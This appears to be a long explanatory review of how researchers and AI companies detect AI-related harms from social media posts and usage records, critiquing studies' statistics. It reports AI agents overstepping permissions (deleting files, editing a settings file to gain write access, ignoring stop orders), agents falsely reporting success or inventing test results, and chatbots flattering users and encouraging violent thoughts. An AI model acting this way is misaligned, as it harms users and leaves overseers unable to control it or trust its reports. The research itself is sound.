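Rowe and colleagues picked three trends to show different patterns of change. The first concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Posts about agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026, both in number and as a share of flagged posts, as tools such as the open-source agent OpenClaw spread. One user's agent deleted their entire home directory while they were away. Another user's coding agent hit an installation error and ran a command from the error message, which let a hacker into the computer. Other agents reported success on work they had never done, so their users could not tell that anything was wrong.

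The second trend is a steady rise in the share of posts about exaggerated claims for AI. The researchers read samples of these posts and found many employees whose managers did not understand AI's limits but had ordered them to use it. The employees then had to work out how to use it and correct its output. The researchers interpret the rise as premature adoption at work, but the subcategory covers misleading marketing of every kind, and the study has no separate count for the workplace.

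The third kind of harm, grief over AI companions, came in bursts. The largest followed OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 and the model's permanent withdrawal in February 2026. Smaller ones followed changes at the companion service Character.AI, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models in April and May 2026. There were 8,477 posts about this grief over the 18 months, 1.5% of all flagged posts, and more than half appeared in three forums.

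The way the researchers chose their forums could produce an upward trend even if harm posts had not become more common. They ranked forums by their share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study, and then collected earlier posts from the highest-ranked ones. Suppose that harm posts make up 5% of every forum in half of all months and 15% in the other half, at random. Forums chosen because they were at 15% in June 2026 would average 10% in any earlier month, so the chart would show a rise even though no forum had changed in the long run. Topics on real forums change more slowly than this, so the false rise would be spread over several months.

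Forums that opened or closed during the study add to the problem. The researchers required at least 60 posts in the two months, so a forum that was full of complaints about AI in 2025 but had gone quiet by May 2026 could not qualify. A forum that opened in early 2026 for users of a new agent could qualify, and would add posts only to 2026.

Rowe and colleagues interpret the overall rise in harm posts as a sign that AI use, awareness of AI and the harms people describe are all growing. They do not list the choice of forums among the study's limitations. That choice hardly affects the finding about grief, because the two largest bursts of posts came well before May 2026 and match known events. The rise in posts about agents also began before May, but new forums may have exaggerated it. The slow rise in posts about exaggerated claims is the hardest to trust, because choosing forums this way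 would produce the same pattern. The researchers could test all three findings by choosing forums based on their posts from early 2025 and checking whether the trends remain.

### A scout, not a counter

Rowe and colleagues call their list a "scouting tool" that should point researchers to concerns worth studying in depth. They concede that Reddit's users are not typical of the public. They also say that they looked for harms that a change of design could fix, and that an economist or environmental scientist might have highlighted others. Another limitation they concede is that nobody can question a language model about its biases as one could a human researcher. They leave it to future work to determine whether users' fears are a reliable early sign of real harm.

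The filter's errors matter little when the search is used to scout for problems. A safety team that reads about an agent running a command from an error message can test its own agent for the same fault, regardless of how many such posts there are.

But the researchers have not tested their further claim that their method cuts the time it takes to detect harms from months to days. They ran the model in August 2026 with categories built from all 18 months of posts, so its count of grief in August 2025 used a category that nobody had defined at the time. Dai and colleagues' replay was a fairer test of early warning, because on each date PuLSE learned only from posts already written.

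### Searching for transcripts

Reddit posts about runaway agents often include no evidence beyond the writer's account. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for posts that included a screenshot of the conversation or a link to it. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, and had funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

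*Scheming* here means that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers do not share. Laboratory tests have produced such behaviour, but critics object that some were contrived to provoke it. The tests also cannot show how often it happens in ordinary use.

The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, use a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm (such as "sabotage" or "yikes"), and contain an image or a link to a chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded almost 95% of these as irrelevant. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining 183,420, including the text in the screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

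Merging posts about the same incident made a large difference, since 112 of the 895 posts were about a single OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails while ignoring orders to stop. The final count still includes five incidents involving the coding tool Replit, even though the researchers describe two of the five posts as later reports of events already counted and another as a round-up. Mistakes like these could change the total slightly but would not explain a large trend.

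The threshold matters much more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182 incidents, and raising it to 7 would leave 30. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library, and published a blog post shaming the library's maintainer after he rejected it. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for anything like this.

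Most of the incidents are also not scheming in the full sense. The researchers counted any "scheming-related" behaviour, so an agent that openly disobeyed an instruction qualified even if it hid nothing. Common Dreams, a news site, left out "related" and reported nearly 700 incidents of scheming. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists only 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involve both overstepping and deception.

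### How well did the scoring work?

Two experts scored 52 posts by the same rules as the model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the model exceeded human agreement, but the comparison favours the model because a joint score evens out each expert's quirks and so is easier to agree with than one person's score. The researchers also tried nine models on these 52 posts and kept the best, which tends to overstate how well the chosen model performs.

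The rarity of the incidents is a more serious difficulty. Only about one in 200 of the posts that Claude Opus 4.6 read scored 5 or more. If it wrongly gave such a score to one irrelevant post in 500, those errors would account for about 365 of the 895 credible reports. A test on 52 posts, which the researchers chose to include examples of each behaviour, cannot detect such a small error rate. Having two people read a random 100 of the 895 posts would give a much better idea of how many are sound.

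### Did misbehaviour increase fivefold?

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. To see whether people were just posting more about AI, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two other counts from X. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. In a statistical model of the daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or roughly 27% after adjusting for the other two counts, which is still far more than chance would explain.

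This adjustment accounts for growth in discussion of AI, but not for growth in its use. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and companies released several new models for agents during the five months. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, incidents could have risen fivefold even if each task was no riskier than before. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the rise could also be explained by more capable models, a greater tendency for models to misbehave, or a change in what people report.

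Other incident collections cannot resolve this question. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries of all kinds in the AI Incident Database from February to April 2026, far fewer than the X search found in about a month. Combining collections can also count the same event twice. For example, the OECD's public incident monitor has an entry for news of the X study itself, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

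### What a shared transcript can prove

A genuine transcript can prove that a behaviour happened at least once outside a laboratory, which is useful when critics suspect that only contrived tests produce it. For example, users posted evidence that a Gemini agent had changed a settings file to let itself write to files it was not supposed to modify. A developer can try to reproduce such a case, and a safety team can turn it into a test.

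Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider transcripts reliable when they are shared as links to the AI company's own website, because users cannot alter what those links show. Screenshots are weaker evidence because anyone can doctor them, and even a genuine one may leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for the behaviour. The researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and unclear cases, but they accept that some fakes may remain.

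An AI agent's motive is harder to establish than its behaviour. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood the request. The most damaging incidents often have ordinary explanations like the second. In one, Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of student work. In another, Google's Antigravity coding tool wiped a whole drive after the user asked it to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say these harms are real but not conclusively the result of scheming.

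Several reports rely on what the AI system wrote about itself. One coding agent invented results to make a bug look fixed, and said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". The invented results are good evidence of misbehaviour, but the explanation is much weaker evidence of why it happened, because a language model can produce a plausible reason on request whether or not it is the true one. The researchers give a similar warning about the reasoning that some models display before they answer.

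Transcripts also can't show how often any of this happens. People rarely post screenshots of agents that followed instructions, and professional developers may often not share their work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. They would need the total number of interactions in which a model could have misbehaved to calculate a rate, and only the AI companies have those records.

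## What do AI companies' own usage records show?

Unlike researchers working from public posts, AI companies have records of total use, so they can calculate what share of it a subject makes up. But those records contain medical histories, business plans and confessions, so companies need a way to learn from millions of conversations without their staff reading them.

### How Clio summarises conversations

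The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explained how it works, and Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Suppose a user asks Claude for help with a letter to a landlord about mould in a child's bedroom. Clio processes the conversation in four steps:

1. *Extract.* Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so the answer here might be "write a complaint about housing repairs".
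2. *Cluster.* Using an embedding model, as PuLSE does, a program groups similar answers. The letter ends up among other letters about rented homes.
3. *Describe.* Claude reads some of the answers in each group, plus some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary.
4. *Drop.* The program discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

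Analysts see only the titles, summaries and counts. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known subjects. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), about 10% of real conversations on Claude.ai cover several subjects, but Clio assigns each conversation to a single group.

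The 94% figure also applies only to the subject of a conversation. The original tests did not cover judgments about how a user felt or how Claude behaved, and Anthropic asks researchers not to cite the figure for them. These judgments tend to be too negative. Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", partly because Clio's instructions encourage it to name harms clearly. Claude will also report a problem in every conversation if the question requires one. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends a classifier with fixed categories instead.

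Clio is better suited to finding things that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's safety team runs it without the size limit or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. One run revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they pointed to a spam operation, and the company banned the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also found that Anthropic's safety filters were flagging combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful. However, Clio is likely to miss a lone case of serious misuse, because a single case does not form a group.

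### What Anthropic reports about Claude

Anthropic takes the same approach in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Earlier editions each drew on a single week of conversations. For the *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic sampled conversations every day, which let it follow use hour by hour.

Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support and medical information. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 pm as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 am. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, but they had dropped sharply two days later.

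A monitor has to allow for these expected changes. A rule that compared each Saturday with the day before would send an alert about personal use every week, and the tax deadline would trigger almost any rule. The increases would be real, but they wouldn't call for action.

The report also covers what people get from Claude, most commonly explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. A typical blog-writing session involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in the chat or Cowork apps, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

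Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because many sessions are now long tasks that Claude carries out largely alone. The company changed its sampling and added new classifiers in response, so a trend that spans several editions may partly reflect the changes in method.

Usage records also stop when the chat ends. To learn what happened afterwards, Anthropic surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to a sample of their sessions. Ten per cent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. Those who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more, and women made up only 12% of the linked sample, so the result is weak evidence about workers in general.

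### What OpenAI reports about ChatGPT

OpenAI published its first large count of ChatGPT use in September 2025, in *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. In July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. About 27% of messages were related to work, 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

In February 2026 OpenAI turned this one-off count into a regular series called OpenAI Signals. OpenAI limits the individual data to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which people generally manage themselves. It also leaves out Codex, its tool for programmers, and warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

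According to the methodology document for the first release, OpenAI takes 100,000 messages a month from accounts whose owners have declared they are at least 18. Software removes identifying details, and language models then classify each message using a fixed set of questions, with the earlier conversation as context. The questions cover whether the message is about work, what its subject is, and whether the user is asking for information, asking for a task to be done, or expressing something without asking for either.

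OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts to limit how much any one message can affect the published results, a technique called *differential privacy*. OpenAI sets the limit, known as ε, at 2, so adding or removing one message can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e², or about 7, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. The guarantee applies to each message rather than each person, so it is weaker for someone who sends hundreds of messages about the same illness.

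The noise has little effect on the main figures. By OpenAI's formula, it typically changes each count by at most about 20 messages. If 1.9% of a month's sample concerns relationships, that is 1,900 messages, and sampling error alone puts the true share between about 1.8% and 2.0%. But noise of 20 messages could greatly distort the count for one subject in a small US state.

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) mostly confirms familiar patterns. For instance, writing and technical help are more common in work messages than in personal ones, and Indian users ask about coding roughly three times as often as the global median. Signals is valuable mainly because its figures are published regularly and anyone can reuse them with credit.

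Yet Signals is poorly suited to watching for harm. The first release contains only shares and rankings, not the total number of messages. It also groups relationships and personal reflection with greetings, small talk, games and role play under "self-expression", so outsiders can't use it to follow the 1.9% figure from month to month. Its figures also exclude anyone who has declared an age under 18, although some of the most serious reported cases involve teenagers.

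### Why shares of messages and shares of users differ

In October 2025, when OpenAI announced better responses to people in distress, it also estimated how many users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so even a very small share is a large number of people:

800,000,000 × 0.15% = 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
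|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

These users' conversations contained a sign of trouble, but ChatGPT did not necessarily harm them, and many may have been ill before they started using it. As with the rare incidents on X, even a tiny error rate matters, because wrongly flagging one unaffected user in 2,000 (0.05%) would account for most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly.

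The 1.9% figure for relationships is a share of messages, while the 0.15% figure for heightened attachment is a share of users, so dividing one by the other does not show that about one in 13 emotional users is too attached. In July 2025, 1.9% of messages was about 342 million a week, which could have come from very different numbers of people. If each message came from a different person, nearly half of ChatGPT's 700 million users would have written about a relationship or their feelings that week. If each person who did so sent 100 such messages, there would be 3.4 million of them, or 0.5% of users.

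Heavy users widen the gap. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat records of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The records held 391,562 messages, including the chatbots' replies, or more than 20,000 per person on average. A person with that many messages counts once in a share of users but thousands of times in a share of messages.

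Readers learn more when a company publishes both the share of users and the share of messages it flags. If users still averaged about 26 messages a week in October 2025, as they had in July, then each person flagged for psychosis or mania sent roughly two to six flagged messages that week, allowing for rounding. Most of these people were probably not discussing delusions all day. The figures cover only one week, so if different people are affected each week, the yearly total will be higher than 560,000, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it.

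Signals could not easily track these signs even if OpenAI added them. Possible psychosis or mania, at 0.01% of messages, would appear in only about ten of the 100,000 messages sampled each month. OpenAI would need to sample many more messages or count users instead of messages.

### What donated conversations add

Outsiders can't rerun a company's classifier on its private records, but they can ask users to share theirs. ChatGPT users can download their whole history and give it to researchers. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as OpenAI's paper, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to do this, and collected 202,590 conversations dating from December 2022 to February 2026.

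The researchers sorted the conversations using the categories OpenAI and Anthropic had published and checked the labels against human judgments. The mix of subjects was close to OpenAI's worldwide figures. In every country, more than half of the conversations were personal, and coursework was about as common as work.

Conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves had grown from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more in each country. To test whether the rise came from new kinds of people joining, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three. The share of these conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81% of these users, so people were changing how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI can make the same comparison for hundreds of millions of users but does not publish it in Signals.

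The study also suggests why the 1.9% figure may understate emotional use. OpenAI's method gives each message one subject, based on what the user wants from ChatGPT, so it could count a message full of distress as a request for advice. One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that nearly all included a request. For example, an Indian user described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. This evidence is limited because only one person read the conversations, and that person did not estimate how common each pattern was.

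Donated conversations can also show how good ChatGPT's answers were, which counting topics cannot. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines the safety of its replies about health, using conversations from the same donors. Donations can also cover more than one company. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 Americans to find where people had to repeat a question or ask what an answer meant. ChatGPT still dominated the data, with Gemini accounting for only 1,813 of about 43,100 conversations on finance.

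Donors are not typical users, however. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people who do small paid tasks online, two-thirds of them men. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) excluded light users by requiring at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) offers some reassurance. It compared 425 people who donated their histories with 342 who did not, and both groups had about one conversation every four days. But all of them were established users who had agreed to take part in research, and people who use AI equally often may still discuss different subjects. Those with the most painful conversations may be especially unwilling to share them.

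Moore and colleagues instead looked for people who had been harmed. They recruited some through a support group and left out records with no sign of delusions, so the 19 histories can't show how common such harm is, but they show what happens in the conversations. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 80% of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

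Messages about romance, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues can't tell whether these subjects kept people talking or came up because the conversations were long. They used a language model to label the messages. Its agreement with human readers was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 among the human readers. That is good enough to find patterns, though the label on any single message could be disputed.

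### Letting outside researchers ask the questions

As well as publishing its own reports, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies in 2026. Anthropic ran Clio on about 250,000 conversations for each group and passed on the results. The contracts let Anthropic review the results for privacy, confidential business information, accuracy and material that could help people break its rules. Otherwise, the researchers could publish whatever they liked.

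The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, users gave Claude tasks that affected others or were hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people keep important tasks for themselves. This finding would be hard to establish from donated chats alone, but it depends on Claude's judgment of what was important, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check it.

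Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch. Its own staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading groupings when applied to Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing than WildChat's. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

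Anthropic also controlled which data it released. It removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly where they described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. The share is small and the reason is sensible, but the researchers had to take Anthropic's word for what the missing groups contained, and some of those may have been the most useful to a regulator.

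Anthropic has invited other researchers to apply, though it found the pilot slow and expensive to run. As a cheaper check, OpenAI could run its mental-health classifier on donated chat histories, such as the 19 that Moore and colleagues collected, and let those researchers compare its labels with their own. This would show how many serious cases the classifier misses, without anyone reading conversations that users hadn't donated.

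### Can a summary reveal a user's secrets?

Privacy protections matter more as outsiders see more of the data. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other identifying phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations. A program then grouped the conversations by subject and summarised each group by quoting a few examples. Of the 52 groups that contained planted details, 50 had at least one appear in their summaries.

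Only 51 of the 1,835 planted details leaked, because each summary quoted little. But a single leak is enough to expose someone if the subject is sensitive, such as anxiety medication. Publishing only groups with at least 25 conversations, and deleting anything that looked like an email address or phone number, reduced the leaks to zero. These steps also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

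Mehta wrote the deletion rules to match the kinds of details he had planted, which makes the zero less impressive. The rules would miss a description such as "the only dentist in the village". The experiment gives a good reason not to quote conversations in public summaries. It can't show whether Clio is safe, because Clio prompts Claude to describe each group without private details instead of quoting users, and the experiment didn't test that method.

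Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results of the three outside studies. The team failed, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the summary echoed the project's own wording.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that this test is too easy. They showed on their own copy of Clio that an attacker who planted conversations could learn an artificial patient's illness in up to 65% of cases, given the patient's age, sex and one symptom. Anthropic replies that a real attacker would not know when a study was happening, and that random sampling would pick up few of the planted conversations. The sample would also have to include the target's own conversation, which is unlikely when a study draws 250,000 from a very large total. The attack is therefore unlikely to succeed against a single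 study, but daily sampling would give an attacker more chances.

Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees like the one OpenAI uses for Signals. These work well for counts but are much harder to apply to written summaries, which make Clio useful for finding problems nobody has thought to count. Anthropic plans instead to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies. That will protect users better, but a new harm usually affects few people at first, so outside researchers will have to wait longer for it to appear in their results.

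## Does a rise in posts mean a rise in use or harm?

Outsiders who can't wait for a company to publish its usage records have to make do with public posts. The number of posts about a problem depends on how many people have it, but also on how readily those people post and how well the monitor finds what they write:

detected posts = users × share affected × chance that an affected user posts × chance that the post is detected

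Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and 1% of them rely on it for emotional support. One in 1,000 of those people posts about it in a given month, and a monitor detects half of the posts. The monitor then counts 50 posts:

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 50

Doubling any of the four numbers would double the count to 100, so an analyst who saw only the count couldn't tell which one had changed. Real counts also include false hits, which made up about 30% of the posts that Rowe and colleagues flagged.

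### How each factor can change

The number of users can grow fast. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT went from almost 350 million weekly users in November 2024 to more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. That growth alone would have doubled the posts about every problem. More than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

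The share of users affected can rise without any new users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. By then, more of them will therefore have asked about a medical worry, even if the product hasn't changed.

The chance of posting jumped when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, because people attached to the old model suddenly had something to complain about. The number of such people can't have changed much overnight. The chance of detection changed when PuLSE, Dai and colleagues' system for monitoring r/ChatGPT, retrained itself in April 2024. Its new therapy feature picked up a rise that the old one had missed.

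A fall in how often each user posts can also offset growth in the number of users. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users a year after its launch and about seven times as many by July 2025. Yet the number of posts on r/ChatGPT did not grow with the forum's subscribers. The average user seems to have become much less likely to post there, so a steady number of posts about a problem could hide a severalfold rise in the number of people who have it.

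### Why people stop posting about what they still do

People tend to post about what is new or upsetting. Dai and colleagues cite earlier social media research on this, and treat a change in a subject's share of posts as a change in what users think is worth posting about. Programming fell from 5.0% of r/ChatGPT posts in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, and education fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. Comparisons with Google Search also became rarer, because people no longer needed them to explain what ChatGPT was.

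Usage records give a different picture of programming, although they cover other dates and a broader category. Technical help, which includes mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. But the total number of messages grew more than fivefold over that year, so the number asking for technical help roughly doubled:

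5 × 5% ÷ 12% ≈ 2.1

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of r/ChatGPT posts about programming | January 2023 to November 2025 | 5.0% to 1.6% |
| Share of ChatGPT messages asking for technical help | July 2024 to July 2025 | 12% to about 5% |
| Number of those messages | July 2024 to July 2025 | Roughly doubled |
| Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | February to June 2026 | Up more than sixfold |

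Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the share fell because programmers were moving to tools outside ChatGPT, such as coding agents. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, with developers still the largest group. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* describes the company's own staff switching from chatbots to agents as their main way of using AI. OpenAI's regular usage figures, Signals, don't capture this growth because they leave out Codex.

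Someone who watched only r/ChatGPT might have concluded that people were losing interest in programming with AI, when they were doing more of it. Programming with AI may have become routine, and Dai and colleagues suggest that people may also have moved to more specialised forums. The usage records point to a third reason, that programmers had moved to other products. Posts about a harm could also decline because people had got used to it or had taken their complaints elsewhere.

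### How a share can rise without a single new post

Using shares instead of counts removes the effect of a growing audience, as long as new users add posts on every subject. But a share also depends on what everyone else is posting about. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day and three of them concern therapy. If 40 posts on another subject move to a different forum, the share of therapy posts rises from 3% to 5%:

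3 ÷ 100 = 3%

3 ÷ (100 − 40) = 5%

Dai and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a surge of posts on a new subject makes an old one appear to shrink. They check the total number of posts to try to rule out both cases.

The reply is convincing for therapy, whose share of posts rose from 0.7% to 3.0%. If the number of therapy posts had stayed the same, the forum's total posts would have had to fall by 77%, and a drop that large would be hard to miss.

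Checking the total is less useful for small changes. Programming and education together lost 7.3 percentage points over the three years. If all those posts had disappeared from the forum and nothing else had changed, a subject that made up 2% of posts would have risen to about 2.16%, an increase of 8%. That exceeds the 5% tolerance in PuLSE's growth test, although an increase that small would take years to cause an alert. A monitor can address this by publishing each subject's post count next to its share. If the share rises and the count doesn't, the analyst should look for another subject that has shrunk.

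### Two figures for emotional use

Chatterji and colleagues found that emotional use made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. Dai and colleagues found that it made up at least 30.5% of the complaints on r/ChatGPT (406 of 1,332) in the week after GPT-5's release. The two groups interpret such evidence very differently.

Dai and colleagues treat the gap as some evidence of how much emotional use affects people, or at least how much people feel it does. A count of messages gives equal weight to a request for a recipe and a plea for help during a divorce. Frequency is therefore a poor measure of importance if a small share of messages matters enormously to the people who send them.

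Posts on X suggest that attachment was a large part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and in 13% the writer reported depending on it for practical purposes such as work. Only 611 of the posts fitted any of the study's themes, and 66% of those expressed attachment. The posts came from people who had joined the campaign, so these percentages can't show how common attachment was among all users.

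Chatterji and colleagues call the 1.9% "fairly small". They contrast it with a 2025 ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders, which put therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI. They believe the ranking was unrepresentative because it drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles. Their objection is sound, even though six of the seven researchers worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in emotional use looking rare. The same objection applies even more strongly to complaints about GPT-5. Its release took away a model that some people were attached to, whereas someone who used ChatGPT for recipes lost very little. The complaints therefore overrepresent the people the change hurt most.

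The 30.5% also depends on a broader definition of emotional engagement than the one Dai and colleagues used for the rest of the forum. Of the 1,332 complaints, 164 (12.3%) had their usual labels for therapy or companionship. They found the other 242 counted in the 30.5% by searching the complaints for related themes, such as grief over lost conversations and criticism of emotional limits on the models. The two usual labels together covered at most about 7% of all posts on the forum, even in their peak months. By those labels, emotional engagement was roughly twice as common among the complaints as on the forum generally, a much smaller gap than the one between 1.9% and 30.5%.

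The units don't match either. The 1.9% is a share of messages sent worldwide over more than a year, and the 30.5% is a share of complaints on one forum in one week. A fair comparison would need the share of *users* who turn to ChatGPT for emotional reasons, which OpenAI has not published. Call this share *e*. If Reddit's users were typical and each person complained once, emotional users were this many times as likely to complain as other users:

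(0.305 ÷ 0.695) ÷ (e ÷ (1 − e))

| Share of users who use ChatGPT emotionally (*e*) | Likelihood of complaining, compared with other users |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 87 times |
| 1.9% | 23 times |
| 10% | 4 times |
| 30.5% | Equal |
| 49% | About half |

Emotional users may have been far more likely to complain than everyone else, no more likely, or anywhere in between. OpenAI's message count is consistent with any of these possibilities, depending on how many such messages each person sends.

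The share of messages is the better guide to what people mostly do with ChatGPT, but the complaints were more useful for deciding whether to withdraw GPT-4o, because they came from the people who would be worse off without it. Neither shows how many people were harmed.

Users who complain can also be right that something has changed but wrong about what. The protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim on successive models and found that their empathy had not changed. A product team that tried to fix the problem by making GPT-5 more empathetic might have been working on the wrong thing.

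### Can a language model tell how people feel?

Many monitors also try to measure sentiment, usually with software that labels each post as positive, neutral or negative. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) did this for posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products and compared the share of each label before and after new models came out. After GPT-5, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5. After Anthropic's Claude 4, the negative share fell by 10.5 points and the positive share rose by 5.3.

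The GPT-5 result fits what other sources say about the backlash, which suggests that the labels capture something real. But a negative post doesn't always mean that someone dislikes a product. The study's worst result was for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. After its release, the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, while the number of posts mentioning only that model rose about 19-fold, from 119 to 2,253. Many of the complaints came from people who wanted to use R1 and couldn't, because demand had overwhelmed the service. If 20% of posts were positive before the release, the average for the whole collection, positive posts would have risen from about 24 to 270 even though their share fell by 8.1 points.

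The same doubt applies to long-run trends. The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025. Users may have become less happy, or happy users may have stopped posting once ChatGPT was no longer new. The negative share does not always rise as products become familiar. For Anthropic's models, it fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025.

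The reliability of these trends depends on how well the labels match human judgment. Three people labelled 150 posts for Rahimzadeh and colleagues. Their agreement score was 0.71 out of 1, so even people often read the same post differently. The language model matched the majority label on 82% of the posts. The table compares the human labels with those from an early, simple prompt and from the final prompt. The final prompt's totals follow from its reported precision and recall.

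| Label | Human majority | Simple prompt | Final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 | 50 | 34 |
| Neutral | 82 | 50 | 65 |
| Negative | 42 | 50 | 51 |

With both prompts, the model detected sentiment in posts that people considered neutral. About a third of the posts it labelled positive with the final prompt were not positive according to the human majority. These errors matter less for a comparison over time if the model makes the same mistakes before and after a release.

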